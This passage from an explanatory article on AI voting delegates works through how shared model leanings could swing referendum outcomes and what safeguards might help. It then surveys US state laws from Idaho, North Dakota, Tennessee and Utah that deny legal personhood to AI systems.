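A delegate could still represent its owner badly. Most owners would leave many questions unanswered, and the model would have to guess their answers. If it relied mainly on the owner's stated ideology, as models did in the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, it might vote against a tax increase that its conservative owner supports.

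Random errors would do limited damage. If delegates were correct about 77% of the time, like the best model in the Brazilian study, and erred equally often for voters on both sides, a 60–40 majority would shrink to about 55–45 but still win.

Shared errors are more dangerous. Suppose a million citizens each have a delegate running on the same model, and 52% of the citizens would oppose a bill if they studied it. The delegates of 600,000 citizens have clear guidance and vote correctly, casting 288,000 votes for the bill and 312,000 against. The other 400,000 delegates have to guess, and the model's leaning makes 60% of them vote in favour. They add 240,000 votes for the bill and 160,000 against, so the bill passes by 528,000 to 472,000.

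Using several developers' models would help if their leanings differed. Suppose ten developers each serve a tenth of the citizens, and each model is equally likely to lean 60–40 either way when it has to guess. The wrong side would then win about 17% of such votes, compared with 50% if everyone used one such model. The real improvement would be smaller because different developers' models share many errors and tend to lean the same way on political questionnaires.

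A better safeguard might be to have delegates abstain or ask their owners when they are unsure. In the example, the bill would then fail by 312,000 to 288,000. But people with little time to instruct their delegates would have less influence, and Lavi's aim is to spare citizens that work.

Lavi's main worry is that somebody would have to organise the system centrally and then give up the power gained by doing so. She calls this almost paradoxical, but argues that developing the system would give it some chance of adoption, which it otherwise wouldn't have. She also worries that people could manipulate the agents through the digital media the agents rely on, and suggests that citizens might choose their own delegate's sources.

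On privacy, she replies that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and that they may not need it once power is widely distributed. That reply fails if all the delegates share a model, because whoever controlled it could influence every vote and might also have access to a detailed political profile of every citizen.

### What the law provides

AI systems already have no rights under existing law, as AI Frontiers explains, so American states don't need new laws to deny robots the vote. By September 2026, states had nevertheless passed four laws to stop courts or officials from recognising AI systems as legal persons, and legislators had introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

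The first was the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), which passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5. The resulting section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It leaves the legal status of existing corporations and other organisations unchanged.

North Dakota followed in 2023, when its Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changed the definition of "person", which now covers individuals, organisations and government bodies but not artificial intelligence. Tennessee made a similar change in April 2026. Its new definition also excludes algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025). The sponsors were thinking partly of elections, and their announcement, the Tennessee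 House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

Utah's law is the most explicit about what it denies to AI. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations, under state law, of an individual or of a person other than an individual. Courts, the legislature, local councils and other bodies that make rules or decide cases may not grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The chapter does not mention voting, but voting is one of an individual's legal rights, so a Utah city that let robots vote in council elections would probably break this law, though a future legislature could repeal it.

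The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. Rost reported in June 2026 that the case, which concerns the separation of powers, was still pending.

Other states have considered going further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do the same and also prevent them from being recognised as spouses. Such declarations are not needed to keep robots off the electoral roll, since corporations are legal persons and still cannot vote for a governor or a president.

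Rost objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. He suggests that each ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that they could have to review it if a body such as the US National Academies found that scientific understanding of AI had materially changed. Either rule would suit a ban on AI voting, because the case for such a ban depends partly on how little anyone knows about whether robots have interests.

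The personhood laws do not clearly settle whether citizens could use AI delegates. A delegate would not need its own right to vote, since the vote would still belong to the citizen. A state that wanted to allow delegates, or to prevent one company's model from voting for millions of people, would have to address that in its election law.
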